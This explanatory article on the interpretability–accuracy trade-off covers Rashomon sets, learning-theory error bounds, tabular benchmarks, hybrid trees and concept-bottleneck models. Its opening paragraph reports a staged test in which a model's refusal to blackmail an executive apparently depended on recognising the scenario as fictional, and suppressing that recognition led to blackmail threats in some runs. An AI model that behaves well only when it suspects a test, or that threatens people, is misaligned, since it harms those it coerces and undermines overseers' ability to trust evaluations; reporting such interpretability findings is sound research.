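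When Anthropic released its circuit-tracing tools to the public, it cited the view of its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that understanding of AI lags far behind its capabilities. But some of its most useful results come from partial explanations. In a staged test, Sonnet 4.5 had the chance to blackmail an executive and never did. When researchers applied the Jacobian lens to the model, "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens's output for early parts of the prompt. When they suppressed such patterns, the model threatened blackmail in some runs. They learned that the good behaviour might depend on signs that the scenario was a test, without explaining the rest of the network.

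The pragmatic approach is better suited to exposing a problem, as this finding did, than to showing that there is none. Suppose a bank uses a language model to read letters from applicants, and an auditor wants to be sure that the model ignores their ethnicity. If an ethnic group appears in the lens just before a refusal, the auditor has something to investigate. But ethnicity may affect the decision without appearing in the lens, just as Sonnet 4.5 broke its lines at the right width with no number in the lens.

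## Why would an opaque model predict better than a transparent one?

Surrogates, SHAP values and circuit tracing would matter much less if transparent models did the same jobs as well as opaque ones. Many researchers have assumed that using a transparent model means giving up some accuracy.

### Where the claim comes from

In "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001), Leo Breiman, the statistician who introduced random forests, made an influential argument that accurate prediction usually takes complicated methods. He described one culture of statisticians that assumed a simple model of how the data arose and estimated its parameters, and another that treated the source of the data as unknown and judged models by how well they predicted new cases. Breiman sided with the second. But he also noticed that many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and critics of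 the trade-off have based their main argument on this observation.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, included a chart of performance against explainability in its call for proposals on explainable AI, with deep learning at one end of the trade-off and decision trees at the other. Rudin points out that the chart isn't based on data and that its axes have no units. She also doubts that it would be fair to conclude that transparent models are less accurate by comparing CART, a decision-tree algorithm from 1984, with a deep learning model from 2018.

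The UK Statistics Authority is more cautious. In *Transparency and explainability*, its guidance for researchers who use machine learning, it says that a black box "may provide better quality or more accurate data" than a transparent alternative, but it gives no measurements to support this. It asks researchers to consider explainable algorithms first and, if they choose an opaque one, to explain why in plain language. In *Improving Explanations*, Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026) describe the existence of a trade-off as contentious.

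### Approximation and estimation error

The argument for a trade-off is that having more models to choose from can't make the best fit worse. Suppose a bank can choose any forest of up to 500 trees. A forest may consist of one small tree, so the best forest must fit the bank's records at least as well as the best small tree.

Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020), in *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts*, put this in a form that doesn't depend on any definition of interpretability. They treat transparency as a constraint, which keeps some models in a class and excludes the rest:

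$$\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h) \;\le\; \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}_I} R(h)$$

Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the whole class of models, $\mathcal{H}_I$ is its transparent part, and $R(h)$ is the share of new cases that model $h$ gets wrong.

The catch is that the bank doesn't know which forest is best for new borrowers. It has to choose one by looking at old borrowers, and it may choose badly. Dziugaite and colleagues use a standard result from learning theory that splits the error of the chosen model $\hat{h}$ into two parts:

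$$R(\hat{h}) \;=\; \underbrace{\min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{approximation error}} \;+\; \underbrace{R(\hat{h}) - \min_{h \in \mathcal{H}} R(h)}_{\text{estimation error}}$$

Approximation error is the error of the best model in the class. Estimation error is the extra error from picking a different model in that class. Restricting the class can never lower the approximation error, but it can lower the estimation error enough to reduce the total error.

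In an invented example, a bank lends in 100 districts of equal size. In 90 of them 70% of borrowers repay, and in the other ten only 40% do. The restricted class has two models, "approve everyone" and "refuse everyone". The larger class allows a separate answer for each district, so it contains 2¹⁰⁰ models, including those two. The bank has three past records from each district and picks whichever model fits them best.

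| | One answer for everyone | One answer per district |
|---|---|---|
| Error on the bank's own records | 33% | 21.3% |
| Approximation error | 33% | 31% |
| Estimation error | almost 0 | 8.5 points |
| Error on new borrowers | 33% | 39.5% |

The larger class fits the records much better but does worse on new borrowers. In a district where 70% repay, there is a 21.6% chance that at least two of the three records are defaults, in which case the model refuses everyone who lives there. With 101 records per district, the larger class does better than the smaller one, with an error rate of 31.0% on new borrowers, two percentage points lower.

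Dziugaite and colleagues relate the estimation error to the amount of data and the capacity of the class. One measure of capacity is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases to which the models in a class can give every possible combination of answers. It is 100 for the district models, since the bank can pick one borrower from each district and find a model for any pattern of approvals. For the two-model class it is 1. If $d$ is the VC dimension and $m$ the number of records, the worst-case gap between training error and true error shrinks roughly in line with

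$$\sqrt{d/m}$$

When the training records far outnumber the VC dimension of both model classes, estimation error is small for both, and the transparent class predicts less accurately if its approximation error is higher. With less data, transparency can reduce accuracy, improve it or make no difference.

If the best model in the larger class makes almost no mistakes, the gap can instead shrink in line with $d/m$, which favours opaque models. With a VC dimension of 100 and 10,000 records, that is 0.01 instead of 0.1, ignoring constants. Choosing a transparent class then reduces estimation error only slightly, so transparent models compare worst with opaque ones on tasks that an opaque model can do nearly perfectly.

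This analysis explains why studies can disagree without any of them being mistaken, but a bank can't use it to determine which case applies. The bounds describe the worst case, and large neural networks often do far better. The analysis also requires deciding which models count as transparent without looking at the training records. An analyst who grows a tree, finds it unreadable and then changes its size limit has broken that condition.

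### The Rashomon set

A transparent class may add very little approximation error on real data if Breiman was right that many models are about equally good, because one of them may be transparent. He called this abundance of good models the Rashomon effect, after Akira Kurosawa's 1950 film in which four characters give conflicting accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, turned the idea into an argument for looking for simple models. They define the Rashomon set of a class $\mathcal{F}$ as every model whose error on the training data is close to the lowest in the class:

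$$\hat{R}_{set}(\mathcal{F}, \theta) = \{\, f \in \mathcal{F} : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta \,\}$$

$\hat{L}(f)$ is the training error of model $f$, $\hat{f}$ is the model with the lowest training error, and θ is the margin. If the best model gets 20% of training cases wrong and θ is 0.01, every model with an error of 21% or less is in the Rashomon set. The Rashomon ratio is the share of the model class that belongs to this set.

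*Disciplining Deliberation* (2024) uses a similar idea to define when a trade-off exists. It arises when the set of accurate models contains no interpretable one, and its size is the accuracy lost by choosing an interpretable model from outside the set.

Semenova and colleagues begin with an artificial case in which the simple models are a random sample from a larger class of 100,000. They calculate how many simple models would guarantee, with 99% probability, that the best of them comes close to the best in the whole class. The number depends on the Rashomon ratio, which is the share of the larger class that is in the Rashomon set. It is 104 if the ratio is 5%, 526 if it is 1%, and 5,156 if it is 0.1%. At a ratio of 1%, each simple model has a 1% chance of being in the set, so the chance that all 526 miss it is about 0.99⁵²⁶, or half of 1%. The calculation uses error on new cases, which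 nobody can observe directly, so an analyst can't check whether the ratio is high enough.

Semenova and colleagues acknowledge that simple models aren't a random sample, so they prove a second result under two different assumptions. Every model in the Rashomon set must have a simple model close to it, and the loss must be smooth, meaning that models with similar outputs have similar losses. A large set then contains many simple models. The first assumption is needed because simple models bunched together in one part of the class may all fall outside the set. Smoothness matters because, if the loss can jump, a simple model may be close to a good one and still be bad. Both assumptions are plausible for loan records but much less so for photographs, because a short rule about a few pixels isn't close to any good image classifier.

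To test the theory, the researchers trained five kinds of model, from logistic regression to boosted trees, on each of 38 public datasets. They estimated the Rashomon ratio by sampling decision trees seven questions deep, with a margin of five percentage points. Wherever the ratio was large, the five kinds of model had training accuracies within about five points of each other and did well on new data. The models sometimes also performed alike when the ratio was small.

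"Large" here meant about 10⁻³⁷%. At that ratio, the random-sample argument would need more than 10³⁹ simple models, but there are only about 3 × 10¹¹ possible trees with seven questions about 20 yes-or-no columns. So simple models must have done well on these datasets because they are much better than random members of the class. The experiment is good evidence that accurate simple models are common on tabular data, but the random-sample theorem can't explain why.

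A model in the set can also be less accurate, by up to the margin. If a bank with 10,000 applicants accepts a margin of five percentage points, it could make 500 more mistakes.

### Why noisy data might favour simple models

Four years later, *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) proposed that Rashomon ratios are often large for data about people because such data is noisy. Whether someone repays a loan depends partly on events that no record contains, such as a later illness. Clerks also make mistakes. Estimates of the share of wrong labels in real datasets range from 8% to 38.5%.

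One argument starts with noise, which makes a model's error vary more from one sample of cases to the next. Training error then becomes a worse guide to error on new cases. Analysts notice this when they test their models on records they set aside, and they switch to a simpler class of models. In that class, a larger share of the models predicts nearly as well as the best one, because adding complexity creates bad models faster than good ones. Some of those good models may be simpler still.

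Arithmetic shows how noise can also enlarge the Rashomon set of a class that stays the same. If someone flips each label with probability ρ, a model with error $e$ will on average appear to have an error of

$$\rho + (1 - 2\rho)\,e$$

If two models have errors of 10% and 14%, flipping 20% of the labels raises their apparent errors to 26% and 28.4%. The gap falls from 4 points to 2.4, so with a margin of 3 points the second model joins the set.

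Semenova and colleagues tested parts of their argument. On four datasets, the tree depth that did best in cross-validation (repeated testing on held-out records) fell as they added noise. Across 19 datasets, the Rashomon ratio was lower for deeper trees and for linear models with more features. When they flipped up to a quarter of the labels in 12 datasets, the number of good trees rose on average.

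They acknowledge that the link between noise and the size of the set of good models rests mostly on experiments and may not hold for other ways of measuring loss. With exponential loss, which penalizes confident mistakes heavily, a single outlier could determine which models count as good.

The ratio in the last step is easy to misread because it compares models with the best one in the simpler class. A class containing a single terrible model therefore has a ratio of 100%. The test on held-out records, which the simpler class has to pass, protects accuracy.

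The source of the noise also matters. If repayment depends on illness and luck, no model can predict that part, and the bank loses nothing by ignoring it. If clerks recorded a fifth of the outcomes wrongly, the 14% model's true error rate is still 4 points higher than the 10% model's, but the bad records hide some of the difference. A bank that chose the 14% model for its simplicity would therefore lose more accuracy than it measured in its tests.

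Semenova and colleagues reject the premise that black boxes are likely to be more accurate in lending, healthcare and criminal justice. Their results give a reason to doubt it where data are noisy and limited. With enough records, as in the district example, the larger class of models can be more accurate even though repayment is very hard to predict.

### What Rudin calls a myth

When Rudin calls the trade-off a myth, she means that it doesn't always hold. A single task on which a transparent model does as well as any other is enough to prove her right. Neither this claim nor her further claim about structured data implies that transparent models are always as accurate as opaque ones. She accepts that some high-stakes task might require a black box, though she says she hasn't come across one.

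The distinction is harder to keep in later work. In *Interpretable Machine Learning*, Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021) say there is no scientific evidence for a general trade-off between interpretability and accuracy, and call the choice between them, in general, a false dichotomy. But they accept that there is "almost always a tradeoff of accuracy with sparsity", particularly for very small models. A sparse model uses few features or rules, and they say sparsity is usually part of what makes a model for tabular data interpretable. If the bank promises applicants a rule list that fits on a postcard, it should expect to lose some accuracy, even if a longer transparent model would lose none.

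Rudin and colleagues also think that most comparisons test the wrong thing. A benchmark compares models' scores on fixed data, whereas an analyst in a real project reads a model, notices something odd and improves the data. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reworking the data after interpreting the results brought significant improvements, and the most accurate models the team found were sparse. This is a good reason to use transparent models during development, but it doesn't show that they will predict better in the end, because anyone can train an opaque model on the improved data too.

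### The cost of finding a transparent model

Even when an accurate transparent model exists, someone has to find it. Dziugaite and colleagues give an example in which the readable version of a rule is hard to find and an unreadable version is easy. Suppose a bank's past refusals follow a rule with three parts:

- the applicant missed payments and has high debts, or
- has no savings and is new in the job, or
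- rents and has defaulted before.

The same rule can also be written as eight conditions that must all hold. Each condition takes one item from each part, such as "missed payments, or has no savings, or rents". A program can find such a list quickly. With 20 yes-or-no features and their opposites, there are 40³ = 64,000 possible conditions. The program starts with all of them and deletes any that is false for a refused applicant. The remaining list reproduces every past decision, but it may contain thousands of conditions.

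For the three-part version, computer scientists have proved that no algorithm can always find a fitting rule in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features, unless a widely held conjecture is false. So the transparent rule is just as accurate but takes far more computation to find. However, the number of records that guarantees a good result grows with the cube of the number of features for the quick method's long list, but only in proportion to the number of features for the short rule.

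Rule lists raise the same difficulty, so Rudin and her collaborators had to build CORELS. Semenova and colleagues noted in 2019 that finding the best sparse linear model or decision tree can also be so hard that no fast method is known even for approximating it.

Building a transparent model takes human work as well as computation. Rudin and colleagues say that the process invariably reveals problems in the data, and that fixing them delays the project. The analyst may not know at first what "interpretable" should mean for the model's users, and may have to revise the definition several times with experts in the field. Rudin adds that universities train researchers in deep learning but not in interpretable methods, and that standard software offers little support for those methods.

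Finding a good transparent model can take a long search, and stopping early can make the advantage of opaque models look larger than it is. If a bank spends an afternoon on a decision tree and a random forest beats it by three points, the bank has learned only that this tree is worse, not that every transparent model is. Semenova and colleagues suggest running several standard algorithms of different complexity as a quick check before a longer search. If they all perform about equally well, an accurate simple model is more likely to exist.

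## How much accuracy do transparent models lose on tabular data?

On most tabular datasets, the best opaque model is a little more accurate than the best transparent one. The gap is large on a few datasets and absent on some others. The gap also depends on what researchers accept as transparent, since a list of seven rules is much easier to read than a model made of 30 curves.

Molnar and colleagues cite an early result by the statistician David Hand, who found that simple models often had more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on a widely used collection of datasets. Researchers have since tested better models of both kinds on many more datasets.

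### Models with at most seven parts

*The Non-Linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (Sofie Goethals and colleagues, 2022), one of the larger comparisons, tested transparent and opaque models on 90 datasets with yes-or-no outcomes. The transparent models were decision trees, rule lists and logistic regressions (linear models that output a probability), each with at most seven parts. The opaque models were random forests, support vector machines and small neural networks, as well as trees, rule lists and regressions with more than 50 parts. The researchers scored each model by F1, which is high only if the model finds most of the positive cases and raises few false alarms.

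The best opaque model beat the best transparent one on 62 of the 90 datasets (68.89%). On the other 28, the transparent model did at least as well. Most differences were small, but a few were very large, and some of those favoured the transparent model.

The gap tended to be wider on datasets where a linear model had trouble separating the two outcomes. It was narrower where more of the data was irrelevant to the outcome, which fits Semenova and colleagues' argument that noise favours simple models. Goethals and colleagues also trained small models on the outputs of the best opaque model, as Craven and Shavlik had done with TREPAN. On average these copies were slightly more accurate than small models trained on the real outcomes, with the gains mainly on datasets where the opaque model was ahead.

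INSEAD Knowledge's summary for managers, *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?*, reports that a transparent model could replace an opaque one without any loss of accuracy on "almost 70 percent" of nearly 100 datasets. By the study's F1 results, that was true of only 31%, and the transparent model did worse on the other 69%. The summary may treat small losses as no loss, or someone may have reversed the figure. The study's figure is the better one to use, since its discussion also concludes that opaque models usually perform slightly better.

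Both sides of this comparison are now out of date. The transparent models were limited to seven parts, which rules out most GAMs because they have one curve per feature. The opaque models did not include boosted trees, although these were already a standard choice for tabular data.

### Additive models

A boosting algorithm grows many small decision trees in sequence, fitting each one to the errors of the trees before it. In popular programs such as XGBoost and LightGBM, a tree can split on any mixture of features, so the result is as unreadable as a random forest. The explainable boosting machine (EBM) lets each tree use only one feature. All the trees that use debts, for example, then add up to a single curve for debts, so the model is a GAM. Rudin and colleagues consider GAMs trained this way very powerful.

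EBMs usually also include terms for some pairs of features, and a program can draw each of these terms as a heat map. In the earlier bank example, one such term could represent the 40 points that came from the combination of missed payments and high debts.

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-Off*, compared seven kinds of GAM with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular datasets, running 68,500 models in a wide search for good settings. They conclude that there is "no strict trade-off" between performance and interpretability on tabular data. Like Rudin's claim about a necessary trade-off, this conclusion could hold even if opaque models outperform transparent ones more often than not.

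*Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* covers far more data, with 216 datasets, but it compares transparent methods only with each other. It tests nine methods for predicting amounts and seven for predicting categories, with some methods in both groups. For amounts, EBMs and symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula, were consistently among the best. For categories, the methods had no stable ranking, and it was hard to predict from a dataset's characteristics which would do well. A bank that wants a transparent model to predict who will default should therefore try several methods.

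The study also reports an "interpretability tax", which refers to training time rather than accuracy. Training took much longer for methods that search for small models. The study compared no opaque models, so it can't show how much accuracy transparent models lose.

### The TabArena leaderboard

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) set up *TabArena*, a public leaderboard that includes an EBM and the strongest opaque models. They examined 1,053 datasets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51. Many of the rest were duplicates, had quality problems or didn't represent a real prediction task. For most models, they tried the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They also tested weighted combinations of the resulting versions of each model, which generally gave the best results.

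The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, a system best known from chess. Two models "play" each other on a dataset, and the one with the better score wins. If one model's rating is $d$ points higher than another's, its expected share of wins is

$$\frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

A 400-point lead corresponds to ten wins for every loss, or a 91% win rate. Erickson and colleagues set the scale by giving a random forest with default settings a rating of 1000.

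The table's ratings come from Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party page that copied the leaderboard on 10 June 2026. The win rates are calculated using the formula.

| Model (best configuration) | Elo | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 1673 | 91% |
| LightGBM | 1433 | 72% |
| XGBoost | 1375 | 64% |
| EBM | 1272 | – |
| Random forest | 1171 | 36% |
| Linear or logistic regression | 962 | 14% |

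The EBM's rating has a margin of error of about 40 points either way, and its range doesn't overlap with those of LightGBM above it or the random forest below it. TabArena kept updating the leaderboard after June, so the current ratings may differ.

The best opaque models clearly outperform the EBM, but the EBM is expected to beat a well-tuned random forest on nearly two-thirds of datasets. A bank that uses a random forest because it assumes that opaque models predict better might gain accuracy by switching to a transparent model, though it might gain more by switching to a different opaque one.

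Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins, not by how much. Suppose an opaque model beats a transparent one on nine datasets out of ten, each time by 0.001 of AUC, and loses on the tenth by 0.05. Its 90% win rate implies an Elo lead of about 380 points, yet its average AUC is 0.004 lower. So a bank can't tell from the 401 points between TabPFN-3 and the EBM how many more defaults it would catch. Selbæk and Hammer measured the size of a similar gap, with other models and datasets, and it was only 0.017 of AUC.

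The EBM on the leaderboard may also be harder to read than one a bank would publish, because its best configuration combines several EBMs with different settings. Adding their curves together gives another additive model, but it may have many more pairwise terms. If the combination averages the models' probabilities instead, the result is no longer exactly a sum of curves. A single EBM is easier to read but would probably score lower.

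The EBM also takes longer to train. On Codesota's copy, it needed a median of 2,930 seconds per 1,000 cases, including the search for good settings, compared with 417 for LightGBM. Once trained, it made predictions faster than LightGBM.

### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN-3, the best single model on the board, is a tabular foundation model, a recent type. Most models on the board learn from one dataset at a time. TabPFN is a transformer, like large language models, and its developers train it once on many artificial datasets. According to Codesota, an earlier version was trained on about 100 million. A bank gives it a table of past loans and a new application, and it predicts the new loan's outcome in a single pass. This is in-context learning, with the past loans as the labelled examples.

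TabPFN is fast and needs no tuning, but it is opaque in an additional way. A random forest is at least a fixed set of questions before the applicant arrives. TabPFN computes each borrower's prediction from all the bank's records at once, using weights learned from data unrelated to lending.

TabPFN-3's lead also comes from a benchmark, TabArena, that includes only tasks where it makes sense to pick the test cases at random, so that they resemble the training cases. Statisticians call such data independent and identically distributed (IID). A bank that uses past loans to predict future ones can't assume this resemblance, because the economy and the bank's customers may have changed.

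*Beyond IID* (2026) extends the comparison to 142 datasets, including two kinds that TabArena leaves out. In temporal tasks, every test case is later than the training cases. In grouped tasks, the model has to predict for a group it hasn't seen, such as a new hospital. On two grouped datasets, testing on randomly chosen cases instead of unseen groups changed the order of roughly a quarter of the model pairs on one dataset and a fifth on the other.

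Foundation models significantly outperformed all the others on half of the datasets and at least matched the best on another 20%. They clearly lost on 42 datasets. Two dataset properties, having more than 100,000 training rows and having grouped data, explained where they did worse. Temporal order made no significant difference after accounting for size. Foundation models had seemed weak on temporal data largely because 57% of temporal datasets had more than 100,000 training rows, compared with 8% of the others.

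Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, and some helped build the model, which makes the unfavourable results easier to believe. But the study left out EBMs, so it can't show whether transparent models fall further behind or catch up when later data differ from the data they were trained on.

Opaque models are getting better and cheaper to run. AIMultiple, an industry analyst, tested TabPFN-3.5, a newer version of TabPFN, and puts the cost of renting the hardware for its whole benchmark at $0.68.

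### Credit and reoffending

Rudin expects transparent models to lose little accuracy in areas such as lending and criminal justice, and INSEAD Knowledge mentions an earlier study of each. In the lending study, researchers built a model of loan default that the average bank customer could understand, and it was just under 1% less accurate than a comparable opaque model. The article doesn't name the study, but the description fits a model that Rudin's team entered in a 2018 contest run by FICO, the US credit-scoring company. The contest asked teams to explain an opaque model of loan default, but Rudin's team submitted a transparent one instead.

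If a transparent model lost just under one percentage point of accuracy, a bank using it on 10,000 applicants would make up to 100 more mistakes. A large lender might think that too many, but a regulator might accept them if every refused applicant could be given the actual reason.

In the other case, INSEAD Knowledge reports that COMPAS was no more accurate than a model that considered only age and criminal history. This agrees with Rudin's comparison of COMPAS with the three-rule list from Broward County. In both comparisons, the other information in COMPAS's 137 questions did not measurably improve accuracy.

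This result shows only that a short rule list can match one commercial product, COMPAS, whose accuracy was low, at 65% in Dressel and Farid's experiment. It is often used as proof that simple models can match complex ones, which it does not establish. To test whether complexity helps, researchers would have to compare the list with well-tuned opaque models on the same records.

Still, there is a reason to expect a small gap here. Suppose half of all defendants have a 35% chance of rearrest and the other half have a 65% chance, and age and criminal history are enough to tell the two groups apart. If everything else is luck, no model can be right more than 65% of the time, however large it is or however many questions it uses, and a model with only those two features can reach 65%.

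### Adding interactions without losing readability

Pairwise terms let an EBM represent interactions between features, but *BAM* (Koike, 2026) argues that the resulting heat maps are often too irregular to check against knowledge of the subject. Koike's model restricts each pairwise term to one smooth hill or valley and adds up 15 of these terms.

The loss in accuracy depends on the data. On a bike-rental dataset, an EBM without pairwise interactions had a root-mean-square error (which penalises large misses most) of 99.8, and adding the interactions reduced it to 49.4. Koike's model, which uses simple shapes, had an error of 66.0, so it kept about two-thirds of that improvement. On a diabetes dataset, plain logistic regression had an AUC of 0.825, Koike's model 0.824 and the EBM with interactions 0.831. Interactions hardly matter there, and logistic regression, the most readable of the three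 models, performs nearly as well as the EBM.

*Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) applies a new method, CALM, to the same bike data. Rentals peak at commuting times on working days and around midday on days off. A plain GAM has only one curve for the hour of the day, so it averages the two patterns and fits neither. CALM uses one curve for working days and another for days off.

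A program decides which features need several curves by training an opaque model and looking for the features whose effect varies most from case to case. For each of these, it grows a small tree that divides the cases into regions where the effect varies less. It keeps only the trees that add something, then fits a curve in each region to the real data. On the bike data, this closed 83% of the gap in error between a GAM and a GAM with pairs. Across 24 datasets, CALM never did worse than a GAM, though it typically needed about eight more curves, and it matched or beat an EBM with pairs on more than half. In a study, 25 participants answered questions more accurately from CALM's plots than from heat maps.

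The effect of temperature on rentals depends on the time of day, so moving from night to morning also switches the temperature curve. This switch can make the prediction jump, but the curve for the hour doesn't show its effect. CALM marks such places on the plots with a dotted line.

*Selecting Feature Interactions for Generalized Additive Models by Distilling Foundation Models* (Jia, Singh and colleagues, 2026) uses TabPFN to find interactions for an EBM. The program hides different combinations of features from TabPFN, measures how its predictions change, and picks the interactions that turn up most often. On small regression datasets, an EBM with four of these interactions had an average rank of 2.26 for absolute error among six models, where 1 would mean it was always the best. XGBoost averaged 3.30 and TabPFN 1.63.

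A transparent model ranked ahead of a standard opaque one, though all the datasets had fewer than 2,000 cases and fewer than ten features. Like Elo ratings, average ranks don't show how far apart the models were. The program also allows interactions among three features, which are much harder to draw than interactions between two.

CALM and the method of Jia and colleagues both use an opaque model during training, but only to identify likely interactions. They avoid Rudin's objection to surrogates because their curves are learned from the real outcomes and make the predictions themselves. If the opaque model picks out the wrong interactions, the final model may be less accurate, but its plots still show how it calculates its predictions.

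### Hybrids that are transparent for some cases

A hybrid model uses a readable model for easy cases and passes the rest to an opaque one. Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, do this with a decision tree in which each end point either gives an answer or defers to the opaque model. They look for the tree with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of cases misclassified} + \lambda \times \text{share of cases deferred}$$

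where λ is the price of leaving a case without an explanation.

Suppose 100 past borrowers reached one end point of a bank's tree, and 70 of them repaid. If the tree predicts repayment for everyone there, it makes 30 mistakes. The bank's forest makes 18 on the same people. If each deferred case adds a penalty λ of 0.05, the total for deferring is 18 + 100 × 0.05 = 23, which is less than 30, so the forest is used for these cases. If λ is 0.15, the total is 33, so the tree is used instead.

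Schwartz and colleagues tried three ways of building such trees. One builds an ordinary tree without using the opaque model, then selects which end points should defer to it. The other two account for deferral during construction, and one of them searches almost exhaustively for the best tree. On 15 real datasets, the three methods' error rates were on average within 0.6 percentage points of each other. So a bank that already has a readable tree could probably convert it into a hybrid and lose little accuracy compared with building a new one.

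Hybrid trees were also tested on photographs of birds, where an opaque network first identifies features that people recognise and a second model uses them to name the species. When a hybrid tree replaced the second model, it was as accurate as a network with 60,000 parameters and explained its answer for 57% of the images. These explanations cover only the second step, so they can show which features led to the answer but not why the first network classified those features as present.

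A hybrid tree's explanation is exact for the cases the tree decides. Everyone who meets the same conditions gets the same answer, which LIME doesn't guarantee. People whose cases are deferred learn only which conditions sent them to the opaque model. A bank could advertise that its hybrid explains 80% of all decisions even if most refusals were in the other 20%. Refused applicants would need a separate figure, the share of refusals made by the tree.

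## What does transparency cost in image and language models?

A column in a bank's table means the same thing for every borrower, so a rule such as "refuse if debts exceed half a year's income" makes sense. A pixel's position in a photograph has no such fixed meaning. The pixel 50 rows down and 80 across may show a beak in one picture and sky in the next, and if the photographer moves slightly, the beak lands on different pixels. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, note that swapping two columns of a table loses no information, but swapping pixels in an image or words in a sentence does. They think this is why models that treat each feature separately remain competitive on tables.

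A GAM for colour photographs 224 pixels wide and high would need 150,528 curves, one for each brightness value, and no curve would mean much by itself. Pairwise terms would add over 11 billion heat maps. Words are easier to interpret, because "dollar" means roughly the same thing wherever it occurs, and Burrell's spam filter could give it a weight. But that filter ignores word order, so "I repaid the loan, not the interest" and "I repaid the interest, not the loan" get the same score.

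Researchers who want a readable image model usually combine a neural network, which turns the pixels into parts that people recognise, with a simple model that uses those parts to reach an answer. People can follow the simple model but not the network.

### Prototype networks

Chaofan Chen, Oscar Li and colleagues, including Rudin, introduced ProtoPNet in *This Looks Like That* (2019). The model identifies a bird by comparing parts of its photo with parts of the training photos.

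A network first turns the photo into a 7 × 7 grid, in which each cell holds a list of numbers describing that area. The model also stores ten prototypes for each of 200 species. Each prototype is the list of numbers for one patch of a real training photo, such as a wing bar or a red crest. For every prototype, the model finds the cell that matches it best and turns the distance $d$ between the two lists into a similarity score:

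$$\log\frac{d^2+1}{d^2+\varepsilon}$$

The small constant ε keeps the score of a perfect match finite. With ε at 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. The model then multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results for each species. A user can see how much each patch added and which training photos it resembled.

The arithmetic is exact, but it relies on a measure of similarity that the network has learned. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues (2021) showed in *This Looks Like That... Does it?* that artefacts from ordinary JPEG compression could lead ProtoPNet to make matches that no person would understand. The user can see that the model matched two patches, but has to guess whether the match was based on colour, texture or something invisible.

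### Concept bottleneck models

In *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020), Pang Wei Koh and colleagues used named properties instead of patches. Their network scores a photo of a bird on each of 112 concepts, such as "black wing" or "hooked beak". A second model predicts the species from those scores alone. If the network has scored a black wing as brown, a user can correct the score and see whether the prediction changes.

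Somebody has to label the training photos with concepts, which is expensive. In *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models* (2023), Tuomas Oikarinen and colleagues avoided this by using a language model to propose the concepts and a model trained on images and captions to score them. This let them work with ImageNet, a collection of photos in 1,000 categories.

| Design | Task | Accuracy with the design | Accuracy of a standard network |
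|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet on VGG-16 | Birds | 76.1% | 74.6% |
| ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | Birds | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, both steps trained together | Birds | 80.1% | 82.5% |
| Concept bottleneck, steps trained separately | Birds | 76.0% | 82.5% |
| Label-free concept bottleneck | ImageNet | 72.0% | 76.1% |

VGG-16 and ResNet-152 are standard image networks. All the networks are old, so these figures are now mainly of historical interest. At the time, the designs usually lowered accuracy by a few percentage points, though ProtoPNet improved on the weaker of the two networks in the table. Koh and colleagues also found that a bottleneck slightly reduced the error in grading arthritis from knee X-rays.

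Training the two steps separately reduced accuracy more, but the resulting scores may have reflected the named concepts more faithfully. In that version, the second model learns from the true yes-or-no concept labels. When both steps train together, the scores can carry extra information, which researchers call concept leakage. For example, the network might score "black wing" at 0.97 for crows and 0.93 for ravens. A user would read both as "yes", but the second model could use the difference to tell the species apart.

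In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021), Anita Mahinpei and colleagues trained a network to score two concepts, whether a handwritten digit was a 4 and whether it was a 5. A second model then used those scores to tell odd from even among the other eight digits. Both concepts are false for all of those digits, so the scores should have been useless, but the second model did better than chance. A more worrying result in *VLG-CBM* (Srivastava, Yan and Weng, 2024) is that even randomly chosen concepts could give about the same accuracy as the leading concept bottleneck models. High accuracy is therefore no evidence that a model uses its concepts as their names suggest.

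Automatic labelling can make this worse. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025), Nicola Debole and colleagues found that labels from large image-and-text models could differ considerably from experts' labels. They also found that a model's accuracy in predicting its concepts was only weakly related to the quality of those concepts on other measures.

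Prototype networks have become easier to correct. In 2025, Jon Donnelly and colleagues, again including Rudin, presented a way to sample the Rashomon set by finding many ProtoPNets with nearly the same training performance. If a user objects to a prototype that matches the background instead of the bird, the program can switch to a model without that prototype and skip the slow retraining. In 2026, Schwartz and colleagues' hybrid trees made the second step partly readable on bird photographs without losing accuracy.

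### Language models with most weights at zero

OpenAI researchers have tried to make the network itself readable. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on Python code and forced nearly all of the models' weights to zero. A unit with few connections is less able to mix unrelated concepts. This mixing, called superposition, is the problem that circuit tracing has to work around.

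After each training step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix, ignoring their signs, and sets the rest to zero. If a matrix has the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.3 and 0.1 and the limit is two, only 0.9 and −0.7 remain. The program starts by keeping all the weights and gradually lowers the limit, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

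Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest circuit that could do each of 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right closing quotation mark. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary, "dense" model that predicted code about equally well.

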